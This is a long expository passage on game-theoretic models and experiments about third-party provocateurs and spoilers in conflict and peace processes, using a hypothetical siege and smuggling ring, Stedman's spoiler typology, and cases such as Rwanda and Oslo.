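Here d is the cost of being caught off guard, and μ is the benefit of being armed when the other side isn't. Each commander also has a cost of acting hawkishly, c, which the other doesn't know. If p is the chance that the other side will be hawkish, then being hawkish yields μ − c + (d − μ)p more than being dovish.

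When d is larger than μ, this advantage grows with p, so hawkishness by one side makes hawkishness more attractive to the other. Economists call such actions strategic complements. After subtracting 4 from every payoff, the stand-down game is a limiting case with μ = 0, c = 2 and d = 4 or 24.

Take μ = 2 and d = 6 as an illustration, and let c be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. There are then three kinds of commander:

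- A dominant hawk, with c below 2, is hawkish whatever the other does.
- A dominant dove, with c above 6, is dovish whatever the other does.
- A moderate, with c between 2 and 6, prefers to match the other side. A moderate with c = 4 is hawkish if p is above one half.

Even without the faction, fear spreads beyond the dominant hawks. They make up 20% of possible commanders, so p is at least 20%, which makes moderates with c up to 2.8 hawkish. That raises p to at least 28%, which makes moderates with c up to 3.12 hawkish too. Reassurance spreads in the same way among moderates with higher costs. Since 40% of commanders are dominant doves, p can't exceed 60%, so moderates with c above 4.4 are dovish, and this reassures others with slightly lower costs. The two processes converge at c = 3.33, with moderates below that value hawkish and those above it dovish. Each side is hawkish one time in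 three, and both are dovish 44% of the time.

The faction is a third player that knows its own commander's c but not North's, and it can stage a provocation or keep quiet. (Baliga and Sjöström suggest Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000 as a possible example.) If South's commander will be hawkish anyway, or could not be made hawkish, provoking North gains the faction nothing and makes North more dangerous. The faction therefore stages a provocation only when that would turn the commander hawkish, which in this example is when the commander's c is between about 3.4 and 4.4.

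1. North sees the provocation. It knows the faction would have kept quiet unless South's commander was a moderate whom fear could turn hawkish.
2. North concludes that South will now be hawkish. It becomes hawkish itself unless it is a dominant dove.
3. South's commander has learned nothing new about South, but knows how North will react. That is reason enough to be hawkish.
4. South's choice confirms North's conclusion.

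The speech matters because the faction's choice to make it depends on something North can't see. The results in the example are:

| | No faction | Faction provokes | Faction keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | – | 10% | 90% |
| South is hawkish | 33% | 100% | 38% |
| North is hawkish | 33% | 60% | 35% |
| Both are dovish | 44% | 0% | 40% |

Even when the faction keeps quiet, both sides are slightly more hawkish than if it didn't exist. Because the faction is known to be a provocateur, its silence rules out the nervous moderates, who would have been dovish if left alone, and the remaining commanders are slightly more likely to be hawks. Baliga and Sjöström compare this silence to the clue in a Sherlock Holmes story, a dog that did not bark. Over all cases, the faction reduces the chance that both sides are dovish from 44% to 36%. Every type of commander on both sides would be better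 off without it, including South's most hawkish ones.

The historian David Fromkin argued in 1975 that terrorism can always be defeated because the target can refuse to respond as the terrorists want. In the model, one possible outcome is that both sides ignore the faction's provocation. If both commanders expect it to have no effect, it has none. But a commander who ignores it while the other side reacts does worse.

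After the provocation, the commanders could try to agree to stay calm, and they have some basis for doing so because it has revealed that South's commander is a moderate. But an appeal for calm is hard to believe, because even a commander who is about to attack wants the other to be dovish. A leader who doesn't respond may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström add a political reward for reacting and find that the panic is the only possible outcome if this reward is larger than d − μ and some technical conditions hold.

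The smuggling ring doesn't quite fit this model, because it wants both commanders to stay armed. If provoking had no downside, the ring would do it every night whatever South's commander was like, and the provocations would reveal nothing about South. The faction in the model has power because it sometimes has a reason to hold back. A downside to each provocation might give the ring such a reason, but Baliga and Sjöström analyze this only for an extremist who wants the other side to be dovish, and they find that a moderate downside leaves the result unchanged.

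The result also weakens if the faction might not know what its commander is thinking. Its silence is then less alarming because it may be uninformed, but an informed faction will provoke more often. Provoking without this knowledge is risky for the faction, since it could end up with a hawkish North and a dovish South, its worst outcome. Baliga and Sjöström find that taking this risk is more likely to benefit the faction when tension is already high.

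Adding a second faction, on North's side, can make things better or worse, because each faction's behaviour reveals something about its own commander and can make the other commander harder to frighten. In the numerical example, it makes things worse, lowering the chance that both sides are dovish to about 33%.

### When the trick fails

The panic occurs only when the actions are strategic complements. Suppose instead that the commanders both want an undefended bridge, and that a clash would be worse for either than letting the other take it. Then μ is larger than d, and fighting becomes less attractive to South as North becomes more likely to fight. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes. With μ = 6, d = 2 and c = 4, South gains 2 by being hawkish against a dovish North, but against a hawkish North it loses 4 by fighting and only 2 by backing down.

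A provocation that makes North more hawkish would therefore make South's commander back down, which is the opposite of what the faction wants. The faction always does best by keeping North calm. Since it does this whatever the commander is like, its behaviour gives no information about the commander and has no effect.

A pacifist in South's camp can influence the outcome here by holding a peace rally when South's commander is likely to yield. The rally signals that South will back down, so North becomes bolder, and South does back down. North gains and South loses, but the chance that both are dovish may rise or fall. In the stand-down game, the same pacifist would have no influence, because a pacifist who wants both sides to be dovish would always send the most calming message, and nobody would learn anything from it.

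The two sides may disagree about which game they are playing. Baliga and Sjöström note that people argued throughout the Cold War about whether toughness would make the Soviet Union back down or become more aggressive. If North is only slightly likely to back down, the provocation still works, and the faction has even more reason to try it. If North is very likely to back down, South's commander no longer expects a hawkish response and the panic doesn't start. The stand-down game has strategic complements, so the commanders in the siege are vulnerable to this panic.

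Baliga and Sjöström apply the model to the attacks on India's Parliament in 2001 and on Mumbai in 2008, which they attribute to militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency, the ISI. After Mumbai, tension rose even though Indian officials clearly distinguished the ISI from Pakistan's civilian government. The model implies that the attacks were mildly good news about Pakistan's leaders, since the ISI would have had no need to provoke a conflict if those leaders were already determined to have one. These cases illustrate the reasoning but can't test it, because outsiders don't know what the ISI believed about the leaders.

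The two models differ on whether it helps to identify the disruptor. In Kydd and Walter's model, proof that South's commander tried to stop the ring and failed can restore North's trust. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, both sides already know who is responsible, and the provocation works anyway. If North worries about South's intentions, South should show what it did to prevent the attack. If North worries that South will panic, that evidence isn't enough, and each side needs to know that the other has decided not to react.

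### Private reassurance, and what a leak changes

After a scare, a commander could write privately to the other side to say that the truce is still on. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models this kind of message between two groups that meet repeatedly. It builds on Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Cycles of Distrust* (2012), in which people sometimes mistake a friendly act for a hostile one, and the mistake sets off a conflict.

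In each period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other, and both choose peace or conflict. Each group is permanently either "normal" or "bad", and members of a bad group always choose conflict. Normal members get 1 from mutual peace and 0 from mutual conflict. A normal member who chooses conflict against a peaceful opponent gets g, which is less than 1, and one who chooses peace when the opponent chooses conflict loses ℓ. Normal members therefore do better by choosing peace if they believe the probability that their opponent will choose peace is above ℓ/(1 + ℓ − g), which is two thirds if g is one half and ℓ is 1.

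The younger member sees what the older one did, but misreads it with probability ε. When they later become the older member and meet someone from the other group again, they remember only that impression. Before that meeting, they can send a private reassurance, which lowers their payoff by k. A member of a bad group can accept the same loss to send the same message and then attack.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov argue that when a reassurance is moderately burdensome to send, normal members sometimes send one after an alarming experience but never after a good one. The bad group copies it just often enough to leave the recipient undecided. If the message is too burdensome, nobody sends it, and if it is too easy, the bad group copies it until it is worthless. They conclude that private reassurance makes new conflicts rarer but doesn't shorten those that begin. A conflict ends only when someone mistakes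 a hostile act for a peaceful one. If people misread a fraction ε of acts, it lasts 1/ε meetings on average, or 20 meetings if they misread one act in twenty.

The proof of these claims has gaps. It relies on someone who had a good experience gaining less from sending a reassurance than someone who had an alarming experience. But by the paper's own formula, the person with the good experience gains more, because they think the other group is more likely to be normal. In the lower part of the cost range, a normal sender also fights after sending the reassurance. A recipient who understood this would never respond peacefully, but the proof has the recipient sometimes do so. A costly private message could still plausibly calm a frightened opponent, and Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite earlier work by Kydd that supports this, but their account of who sends it and when is unproven.

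They also consider a reassurance that the sender gives up nothing to make. It conveys no information, because both normal and bad senders want the recipient to be peaceful and would choose whichever words worked best. The hardline faction also gives up nothing by speaking, but its messages are informative because it wants to provoke North only when the commander is of certain types.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then suppose that a costly reassurance sometimes leaks. The public and everyone in later meetings learn that someone sent it and whether the meeting ended in peace. The same conditions can then produce either a "peace trap", in which the first leaked success leads both groups to choose peace from then on, or a "conflict trap", in which a leaked failure leads both to fight from then on.

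This part of the argument is more secure because it needs much less of the earlier proof. Members of a bad group never choose peace, so one public success proves that both groups are normal, and each can expect the other to be peaceful next time. A public failure proves much less, because one normal group may have been too frightened to respond. But if everybody expects a fight after a public failure, fighting is each side's best choice, and the expectation comes true. The groups could also have agreed to forgive one failure. If people gradually forget leaks, the traps last a long time instead of forever.

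Gyarmathy and Lukyanov also claim that a leaked failure makes an existing conflict last longer. Their proof covers only the low-cost range, where the recipient's behaviour makes no sense, so the claim is better read as a conjecture. They recommend public pledges where audiences can rally around one success, and back-channels where they can't.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2024) links private misperceptions to conflict traps and public ones to eventual cooperation, so publicity isn't harmful in itself. If North and South both know that North misread a signal, they can allow for the mistake. But if only North saw the supposed hostile act, South may see North's response as unprovoked aggression.

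### Interception followed by exposure

In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, messages leak by accident and no one chooses which ones to reveal, so we can only infer what it implies about a disruptor who reads private letters.

The most obvious difference between an accidental leak and a leak by the ring is that the ring chooses what to publish. Suppose the two sides make a hundred private overtures over several years, of which eighty succeed and twenty fail. If one in ten leaks at random, the public hears of eight successes and two failures on average. A ring that had copies of all the letters and could publish ten would publish ten failures. If the first leak settles what everyone expects, an accidental leak leads to lasting peace 80% of the time and a leak by the ring never does.

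People who know that the ring publishes only failed overtures shouldn't conclude that most overtures fail. But the next overture may still fail, because in the conflict trap each side fights because it expects the other to, whatever the leaker's motives. To escape, each side would have to be confident that the other had also discounted the leak.

The ring could also publish South's letter before North has answered it, so that North has to respond with its own hardliners watching. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov cite Kurizaki's finding that making diplomacy public can make a peaceful concession more politically damaging. Baliga and Sjöström's reward for reacting to a provocation would also push North away from conceding. Exposure could then cause the failure that the ring wants the public to see, although neither model includes a disruptor who uses exposure this way.

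Publishing early is risky for the ring. If North accepts the offer anyway, everyone learns that both sides kept their word even when it hurt them politically, and the next truce will be harder to disrupt. Publishing also reveals that the ring can read the couriers' letters, so the commanders may change their route. A patient ring might prefer to keep reading in secret, wait for an overture to fail on its own, and then publish it.

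## Experiments in which people face a disruptor

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, panic requires a third party who knows when a provocation will succeed and two sides who infer what it means. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, tested whether people do either. They paid 200 subjects, recruited at a university in Mexico City, to play a version of the model.

### A provocateur in the laboratory

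Two players each chose between a hawkish and a dovish action, which the experimenters labelled A and B to keep the wording neutral. Each player's points were:

| | The other is dovish | The other is hawkish |
|---|---|---|
| Dovish | 95 | 10 |
| Hawkish | 105 − c | 95 − c |

As in the model, each player knew only their own cost of being hawkish, c, which was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 95. Players with c below 10 were dominant hawks, those with c above 85 were dominant doves, and the remaining 79% were moderates, who did best by matching the other side. If everyone had reasoned as the theory assumes, the half of players with c below 47.5 would have been hawkish.

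Some groups had a third player, who saw Player 1's cost and then sent both players a public message, either A or B. Everyone knew the third player's payoffs. A "peacemaker" earned the most, 150 points, when both players were dovish. A "provocateur" earned 150 when Player 1 was hawkish and Player 2 dovish, but only 10 when both were dovish. Participants played 12 paid rounds, with new partners and randomly drawn roles each time.

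According to the theory, provocateurs should have sent the hawkish message about 11% of the time, when Player 1's cost was in the middle range where fear could change the decision. They sent it 49.5% of the time, and their choice was not significantly related to the cost they had seen. Peacemakers sent it 8.9% of the time, perhaps by mistake.

Since the messages revealed nothing about Player 1, players could have ignored them. They didn't, as these rates of hawkish play show, after adjustment for players' costs:

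| Third party and message | Hawkish choices |
|---|---|
| No third party | 36% |
| Peacemaker, dovish message | 15% |
| Peacemaker, hawkish message | 57% |
| Provocateur, dovish message | 23% |
| Provocateur, hawkish message | 46% |

The 57% figure is the least reliable, because peacemakers sent only 15 hawkish messages. Assuming the two players chose independently, both were dovish about 41% of the time without a third party, 29% after a provocateur's hawkish message and 59% after a provocateur's dovish one.

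Even so, players who faced a provocateur were no more hawkish overall than players who faced no third party (33.8% against 36.4%, before adjusting for costs). Peacemakers cut the rate to 18.5%. Provocateurs sent the dovish message half the time, which cancelled their influence and reduced their earnings. At the response rates in the table, a hawkish message was worth about 59 points to a provocateur and a dovish one about 37. A provocateur who sent the hawkish message more consistently would probably have done more damage, unless players had started to discount it.

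Other participants met a third party only after playing 12 paid rounds without one. They no longer responded to peacemakers, but they were hawkish 49% of the time after a provocateur's hawkish message and 37% after a dovish one. These provocateurs sent the hawkish message 55% of the time, so about 44% of choices were hawkish overall. This may mean provocation worked better on experienced players, but no group played the two-player game twice as a comparison.

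### Why the messages worked

Evdokimov and Garfagnini explain the result with Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that stands out enough for each person to expect the others to choose it. A player who wants to match the other player hears "A" and knows that the other heard it too. If the other seems likely enough to follow the suggestion, the player should follow it as well. Neither player has to trust the sender or learn anything from the message. On this account, the smuggling ring could frighten both commanders with a public rumour of fighting at dawn even if both knew the ring had started it. A mediator could use a public call for calm in the same way.

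Evdokimov and Garfagnini considered several other explanations. The messages didn't depend on Player 1's cost, so they can't have worked by revealing it. If players had cared about the third party's earnings, a provocateur's presence should have made them more hawkish whatever the message, but it didn't. Risk aversion would have pushed the rate of hawkish play above one half, but the rate was below one half in every condition. Concern for the other player's earnings could explain those low rates, but Evdokimov and Garfagnini saw no reason why players would care about each other and not about the third party.

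They also conclude that players largely ignored the sender's motives, since the effects of dovish messages from peacemakers and provocateurs did not differ significantly. The evidence for this is weaker, because switching from a dovish to a hawkish message raised hawkish play by 42 percentage points when the sender was a peacemaker but by 23 when it was a provocateur, as we would expect if players partly distrusted provocateurs.

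An earlier experiment found that the adviser's motives did matter. In *How effective is advice from interested parties?* (Kuang, Weber and Dana, 2007), two players chose between options a, b and c. If their choices matched, they earned 6 points each for a, 5 for b or 4 for c, and otherwise they earned nothing. A third player earned 5 points if both chose b and nothing otherwise. Without advice, 61% of players chose b, apparently out of fairness to the third player. When the third player recommended b, 63% chose it, and both players chose it in 31% of pairs. When a student with nothing at stake recommended b, 81% chose it, and both players chose it in 75% of pairs.

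The groups had only 18 to 32 players, and the differences in individual choices were only borderline significant. The order of play also mattered. Among the 18 people who had already played one round without advice, 83% chose b when the third player recommended it.

The two experiments may have had different results because players could predict the message only in Kuang and colleagues' game. Every interested adviser there recommended b, as anyone could have predicted from the payoffs. The provocateurs in Mexico City sent each message about half the time, so players couldn't tell in advance which action the message would single out. If this explanation is right, a disruptor who always calls for the same action will lose influence, and one who speaks through an apparently neutral party will keep it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

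Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested the same theory in two more experiments. In some versions, more players chose the aggressive action when a third party made a recommendation, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Khan suggests that players may have ignored the recommendations, seen the peaceful option as safe, disliked unequal outcomes or aimed for the best joint result. So there is little laboratory evidence that a known provocateur increases conflict on average, though Evdokimov and Garfagnini's results show that a particular hawkish message can increase it.

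### Opponents nobody can identify

Players in these games knew who the third party was and what it wanted, but *Adversarial Coordination on Social Networks* tested disruptors who were hidden among the people trying to agree. The researchers recruited 556 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and ran 1,080 games.

In each game, 20 players had 60 seconds to settle on the same colour, red or green. They could change colour at any time but saw only the colours of their neighbours in a network. Each received 15 cents for playing and another 20 cents if all 20 players agreed. The researchers added zero, two or five opponents, who looked like everyone else and earned a 40-cent bonus if the group failed. In some games, players could also send instant messages to their neighbours.

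The group reached agreement in 58% of games with no opponents, and less often as the number of opponents rose. The decline was partly due to the opponents' positions in the network. In 16% of games with two opponents and 34% of games with five, ordinary players in one part of the network were connected to those in another only through an opponent. Groups agreed in 14 to 15% of these games. The rate would be about 17% if the two parts had no contact, assuming each had a 58% chance of agreeing internally and they had an even chance of picking the same colour (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.5).

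Messages helped more when there were more opponents, making agreement 23.5% more likely with no opponents, 35.1% with two and 54.5% with five. They helped even when opponents separated parts of the network, nearly doubling the success rate with five opponents. The researchers found this surprising, but each part also had to agree internally, and players could still use messages for that. If messages raised each part's chance of agreeing by 23.5%, they would raise the chance that two parts both agreed by about 53%.

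The researchers also marked some players as trustworthy, so that their neighbours knew they weren't opponents. This made little difference overall, but it helped when there were five opponents, at least two trusted players and a way to send messages.

The opponents were surprisingly restrained. They tended only weakly to choose the colour their neighbours had not chosen. Their messages were more misleading than other players', except when a lie would have been obvious. When one colour led by more than three among their neighbours, they were no more likely than other players to recommend the other colour. The researchers suggest that opponents held back to avoid detection, but the opponents might also have found the task difficult or disliked spoiling the game for others.

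The paper reports that an opponent sent 3.9 messages per game on average, while an ordinary player sent 20.6. These may not be per-person figures, since an ordinary player would have had to type a message about every three seconds while also watching the colours change. If they are totals for all the players in each role, both kinds of player sent roughly one message each, and the difference mostly reflects how many more ordinary players there were. If they are per person, a wish to stay hidden can't fully explain why opponents sent so few, because trusted players, who had nothing to hide, averaged only 5.6.

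The researchers then simulated games without messages, using rules fitted to how people had played. When they put just two opponents in the positions that gave them the most distinct neighbours, the simulated groups rarely agreed, even if trusted players had taken the best positions first. A disruptor's position in the network may therefore matter more than how much it says.

### Reading messages, and blocking them

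In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, Cason and Mui (2007) studied a disruptor who could read other people's messages. A leader could take money from one or both of two "responders", and the attempt failed only if both responders paid to challenge it. When the responders could exchange messages, the share of cases in which the leader took nothing rose from 7% to between 25 and 37%, depending on whether they communicated before or after the leader's decision. When the leader could see the messages, responders changed what they wrote, and leaders used the messages to decide whom to target.

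The leader could also buy off one responder. In Cason and Mui's (2012) *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, the leader gained 3 units by taking 6 from one responder, and gave 1 of those 3 to the other. The smuggling ring could do something similar by giving South's commander a share of its profits. Private messages still raised the rate of joint resistance from 7% to 15% among players who changed partners every round. Joint resistance depended largely on the bribed responder's message. Both responders resisted in 48 to 70% of cases when both had promised to, but in at most 4% when only the victim had.

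Playing repeatedly with the same people helped the leader as well as the responders, because leaders retaliated against bribed responders who had resisted earlier. In one set of sessions, the researchers shuffled the responders' labels every round so that the leader couldn't tell who had resisted. Bribed responders then resisted significantly more often. Hiding who resisted can therefore help two sides coordinate, even if it doesn't improve communication between them.

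A brief search found no experiment in which a third player could block messages between two people trying to coordinate, and so no direct evidence on whether people treat a missing reply as a refusal, an accident or sabotage. An experimenter could test this with two groups that lose the same proportion of messages. Messages would be lost at random in one group, a third player would choose which to block in the other, and the experimenter would tell players which group they were in.

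### Small stakes and new partners

In Evdokimov and Garfagnini's experiment, a dovish player who met a hawkish one earned 85 points less than if both had been dovish, a loss of a little under 60 US cents. Most players also needed much less reassurance than a commander who might be overrun. Among those whose best choice depended on the other side, only about one in twelve needed to be at least 92% sure that the other would be dovish, the level required in the harsh stand-down game. A hawkish message that sways a few people in the laboratory might sway many more if most of them were already that close to arming.

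Higher stakes could also make people more careful about who is speaking, so it isn't clear whether these experiments overstate or understate the effect of a message. They probably understate the disruptor's skill, because participants took turns as provocateur for only a few rounds and earned an average of about $14 for the whole session. Professional negotiators may be better than students and online workers at recognising a provocation, or may have more reason to fear looking weak if they ignore one.

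Players changed partners every round, so they couldn't build trust or learn how a particular provocateur behaved. The two players in Evdokimov and Garfagnini's game also couldn't talk to each other. The results show what a third party can do when it is the only one speaking, but not whether its hawkish message would still have worked if Player 1 could have sent Player 2 a short reassuring message.

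## The record of spoilers in peace processes

Factions in a civil war have far more at stake than Evdokimov and Garfagnini's provocateurs, and they are armed. Stedman (1997) argued in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* that spoilers are the greatest danger to peace processes. He defined them as leaders and parties who believe that an emerging peace threatens their power, worldview or interests, and who use violence to undermine it.

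The definition of a spoiler applies only once at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a peace pact or signed a comprehensive peace agreement. Anyone who attacks them before then counts as an ordinary combatant.

### Stedman's types and remedies

In a version of the article published in 2000, Stedman sorts spoilers mainly by what they want. A limited spoiler has a bounded demand, such as a share of power or safety for its followers, though it may accept heavy losses to get it. A total spoiler wants exclusive power, won't change its aims, and signs agreements only for tactical advantage. A greedy spoiler's aims grow when it can pursue them with little loss or risk, and shrink when it can't. The smuggling ring in the siege is probably greedy, since it could keep demanding more in return for cooperating.

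Spoilers also differ in whether they have joined the agreement. Outside spoilers have not, and they tend to use open violence, such as assassinating moderates or timing massacres to coincide with progress in the talks. Inside spoilers sign the agreement and then fail to carry it out. They have reason to hide their opposition, complying just enough to look sincere while keeping their forces ready.

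Stedman describes three strategies for "custodians", the outside states and organizations that oversee a settlement. Inducement means giving the spoiler what it wants. Socialization means setting standards of acceptable behaviour, rewarding or punishing the spoiler by those standards, and trying to persuade it of their value. Coercion means punishing the spoiler or reducing its ability to do harm. One form of coercion is the "departing train", in which custodians announce that the process will go ahead on a fixed date with or without the spoiler. Another is a threat to withdraw the peacekeepers.

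Inducement suits a limited spoiler, provided that the other parties can live with its demands. A greedy spoiler needs long-term socialization, because concessions alone encourage it to ask for more. Custodians have to defeat a total spoiler or leave it behind. Stedman compared five cases from the 1990s:

| Spoiler | Type | Main strategy | Did custodians contain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RENAMO, Mozambique | Limited | Inducement and socialization | Yes |
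| Khmer Rouge, Cambodia | Total | Departing train | Yes |
| UNITA, Angola | Greedy | Inducement | No |
| State of Cambodia (the incumbent government) | Greedy | Inducement | No |
| CDR (a Hutu extremist party), Rwanda | Total | Threatened withdrawal | No |

The strategy suited the type of spoiler in both successes and in none of the failures. This pattern is weaker evidence for the theory because Stedman used the same five cases to refine it. He also counts a case as a success if the spoiler ended up weaker relative to its opponents, which is a less demanding standard than lasting peace. The cases aren't independent either, since the United Nations was the main custodian in all five and some of its staff carried lessons from one case to another.

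Rwanda shows how much can depend on correctly judging why one side is stalling. In August 1993 President Juvénal Habyarimana and the mostly Tutsi rebels of the Rwandan Patriotic Front signed the Arusha Accords, which provided for a shared transitional government. Habyarimana then put off forming it. Analysts disagreed about whether he wanted the deal to collapse or feared that hardliners would kill him for carrying it out. On 11 January 1994 Roméo Dallaire, the UN force commander, cabled headquarters that a defector had described militias trained for genocide. The defector also said the extremists planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers to drive the UN out.

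In Rwanda, the UN mainly tried to make President Habyarimana comply with the peace agreement by threatening to leave. Stedman concludes that the threat put pressure on Habyarimana but emboldened the CDR, which had everything to gain from a UN departure. The international custodians of the peace process had treated the two as a single spoiler, although Habyarimana was inside the process and the CDR was outside it. More than 800,000 people died in the genocide that followed.

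### Critics of the label

Calling someone a spoiler implies that the proposed peace deserves to survive. Newman and Richmond (2006), in *Peace Building and Spoilers*, object that a party may have good reasons to reject the terms, such as wanting a fairer agreement, and that the other side can mistake its reasonable demands for sabotage. They also point out that mediators can encourage spoiling, for example by making concessions to whoever threatens to walk out.

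Stedman tells custodians to judge whether a spoiler's demands are legitimate, but custodians usually want the deal to go through. The two sides risk dismissing every objection as sabotage and missing a warning that the agreement won't hold.

Other critics doubt that spoilers come in fixed types. *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories*, a student essay published by E-International Relations, summarises Greenhill and Major's 2006 argument that a faction's behaviour depends mostly on whether it thinks it can improve its position by force, and how much risk it will accept. In their view, any faction may turn greedy when the balance of power allows, so custodians should watch who is gaining strength and spend less time on what leaders privately want. The essay also cites Zahar, who notes that Yasser Arafat, leader of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), changed course so often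 between 1993 and 2001 that observers struggled to place him in any category.

Greenhill and Major disagree with Stedman mainly about whether limited and total spoilers exist as separate kinds, since his greedy spoiler already responds to costs and risks. Stedman points to leaders whose departure made a settlement possible, such as Ian Smith in Rhodesia and P. W. Botha in South Africa. These cases are some evidence that leaders' personal aims matter, but leaders often fall because their side is losing strength, as Greenhill and Major would expect.

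Some writers support Stedman's approach. Krasner and Eikenberry (2018), in *Conclusion*, which closes a collection on civil wars, argue that irreconcilable parties exist and that ending such wars often takes military victory or partition. CoESPU (2020), an Italian police training centre for peace missions, published a defence of Stedman's decision to count only violent actors. It argues that deliberate slowness in carrying out an agreement is often just a way of doing politics, and that including it would make the term "spoiler" too broad. Yet a definition that requires violence fits outside spoilers much better than inside ones. Stedman's own inside spoilers mostly stall and conceal, and Habyarimana is on the list chiefly for delay.

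### What the counts show

Many peace efforts fail with or without a spoiler. Walter's *Committing to Peace* examines every civil-war negotiation between 1940 and 1992. The parties signed a bargain in 62% of them but failed to implement almost half of those bargains, so only about a third of negotiations led to an implemented settlement.

*Fighting Over Peace* (Reiter, 2016) contains the broadest count of spoiling. It combines case studies with statistics on 300 civil-war agreements from 1990 to 2011. Reiter finds that most agreements never face a spoiler. Earlier researchers had tended to study prominent cases in which spoiling occurred, which made it look more common and more dangerous than it was.

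The consequences also vary widely. In Angola, Jonas Savimbi's UNITA rejected its election defeat in 1992 and returned to a war that killed about 300,000 more people. In Guatemala and El Salvador, right-wing paramilitaries attacked settlements in the early 1990s to little effect. *Peace Processes and the Role of Spoilers* (Nascimento, 2018) summarises findings that spoiling seriously threatens an agreement only in particular circumstances and sometimes strengthens it. Most groups that try to destroy an agreement are too weak to do it alone, and the parties often expect the attacks. The danger is greater when an outside group acts for a government that doesn't want to comply, or when the negotiators left out someone powerful.

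Nepal is one case where a threat may have helped. The government and Maoist rebels signed a peace agreement in November 2006. Months later the rebels withdrew, threatened to resume the war, and demanded changes, including a different way of electing parliament. The government revised the electoral system, the rebels returned, and the country was still at peace when Reiter wrote. This suggests that it is a mistake to count a walkout as a failed peace, since the parties may be using it to finish negotiating.

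*Spoiling the Peace or Seeking the Spoils* (Findley 2007) divides peace processes into three stages: the decision to negotiate, the agreement, and its implementation. Findley used computer simulations of factions to generate predictions, then tested them on all civil wars from 1945 to 1999 and on case studies of Bosnia and Rhodesia. Spoiling occurred throughout the process, often with different motives and effects at each stage. A single success rate for spoilers would hide these differences.

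Findley later worked with Joseph Young on terrorism during civil wars, using a large database that covered countries such as Angola, Colombia and Iraq. They found that terrorism by marginal groups can derail a peace process and that attacks after a lull often lead to renewed war, according to American University's *Spoiling for a Fight* (2016). They did not try to establish why each group attacked, so their results show what tends to follow terrorism, whether or not anyone meant to spoil a deal. Young said the groups behind attacks in Colombia during the talks with the FARC guerrillas might be trying to wreck the process or might want to join the talks.

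Page Fortna, a political scientist at Columbia University, found that rebels who use terrorism in civil wars seldom win or gain concessions but make the wars harder to end, according to Defense One's *How Terrorism Prolongs Conflict But Loses the War* (2015). Terrorism therefore serves a faction that aims to prolong the war for profit, like the smuggling ring, better than one that wants victory. Thomas (2014) argues in *Rewarding Bad Behavior* that terrorism may still be a rebel group's best available option, because it can push a government to negotiate.

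*Spoilers at the table*, a paper scheduled for a conference in January 2027, uses data on attacks over time to compare violence against civilians at different stages of negotiation. No stage of agreement was reliably associated with fewer attacks. Partial agreements were associated with about 13% more violence, and renewals of pre-negotiation agreements with about 28% more. The paper's explanation is that armed groups reduce violence only if they trust the state to keep its word and expect to gain more from restraint than they lose. Renewals may not themselves increase violence, however, because parties have most reason to renew an agreement when it is already breaking down.

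### Why raw success rates mislead

Spoilers don't attack agreements at random. Stedman's outside spoilers attack when talks make progress, so they may mostly target the deals most likely to succeed. Other factions may attack a deal because it is already weak and another attack seems worthwhile. If terrorism can make a government negotiate, as Thomas argues, some negotiations also happen because of earlier attacks.

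These patterns can reverse the apparent effect of an attack. Take 100 invented agreements, of which 50 are sturdy and 50 are shaky. Without an attack, 10% of the sturdy ones and 60% of the shaky ones fail. In each row below, spoilers attack half of the 100:

| Which agreements spoilers attack | Real effect of an attack on the chance of failure | Failure rate if attacked | Failure rate if not attacked |
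|---|---|---|---|
| 40 shaky, 10 sturdy | None | 50% | 20% |
| 10 shaky, 40 sturdy | Adds 20 percentage points | 40% | 50% |

In the top row, attacks have no effect, but they appear to more than double the failure rate. In the bottom row, each attack makes an agreement more likely to fail, but attacked agreements still fail less often than the rest because spoilers chose the strongest ones.

Researchers can adjust for how strong an agreement looked beforehand, but they have less information about it than the spoiler had. Datasets of signed agreements, such as Reiter's, also omit negotiations that a spoiler stopped before anyone signed. By Walter's count, 38% of negotiations never reached a signature. Records of attacks likewise omit factions that got what they wanted through a quiet threat.

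Comparing bombs that killed people with similar bombs that failed to go off could reduce the problem, because luck plays a large part in the outcome. The comparison would measure the effect of casualties rather than of the attempt, but casualties are much of what the two sides react to.

### The Israeli-Palestinian process in the 1990s

Israel and the PLO signed the first Oslo accord in September 1993 and agreed to carry it out in stages. Israel would hand over parts of Gaza and the West Bank, a new Palestinian Authority would govern and police them, and the two sides would settle borders, Jerusalem, refugees and Israeli settlements later. This schedule gave each side years to judge the other's conduct before the hardest decisions, and opponents of the accord could use that time to influence the judgment.

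The accord had violent opponents on both sides. On 25 February 1994 Baruch Goldstein, an Israeli settler, killed 29 Palestinians at prayer in Hebron, and the PLO suspended talks. In April Hamas, the Islamist movement that rejected the accord, carried out suicide bombings in the Israeli towns of Afula and Hadera, which it described as revenge for Hebron. Even so, the two sides signed an agreement on Gaza and Jericho on 4 May. More bombings followed over the next year, but the two sides signed a second, larger accord in September 1995.

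On 4 November 1995 Yigal Amir, an Israeli who opposed the Oslo accords, assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin. The murder initially strengthened support for the process, and Rabin's successor, Shimon Peres, led comfortably in the polls. In January 1996 a booby-trapped telephone killed Yahya Ayyash, Hamas's best-known bomb-maker, in an operation widely attributed to Israel. Two weeks later Arafat won the Palestinian presidency with almost 90% of the vote. Between 25 February and 4 March, four suicide bombings in Israel killed nearly 60 people, and Peres's lead disappeared. On 29 May Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of the accords, beat Peres by about one percentage point.

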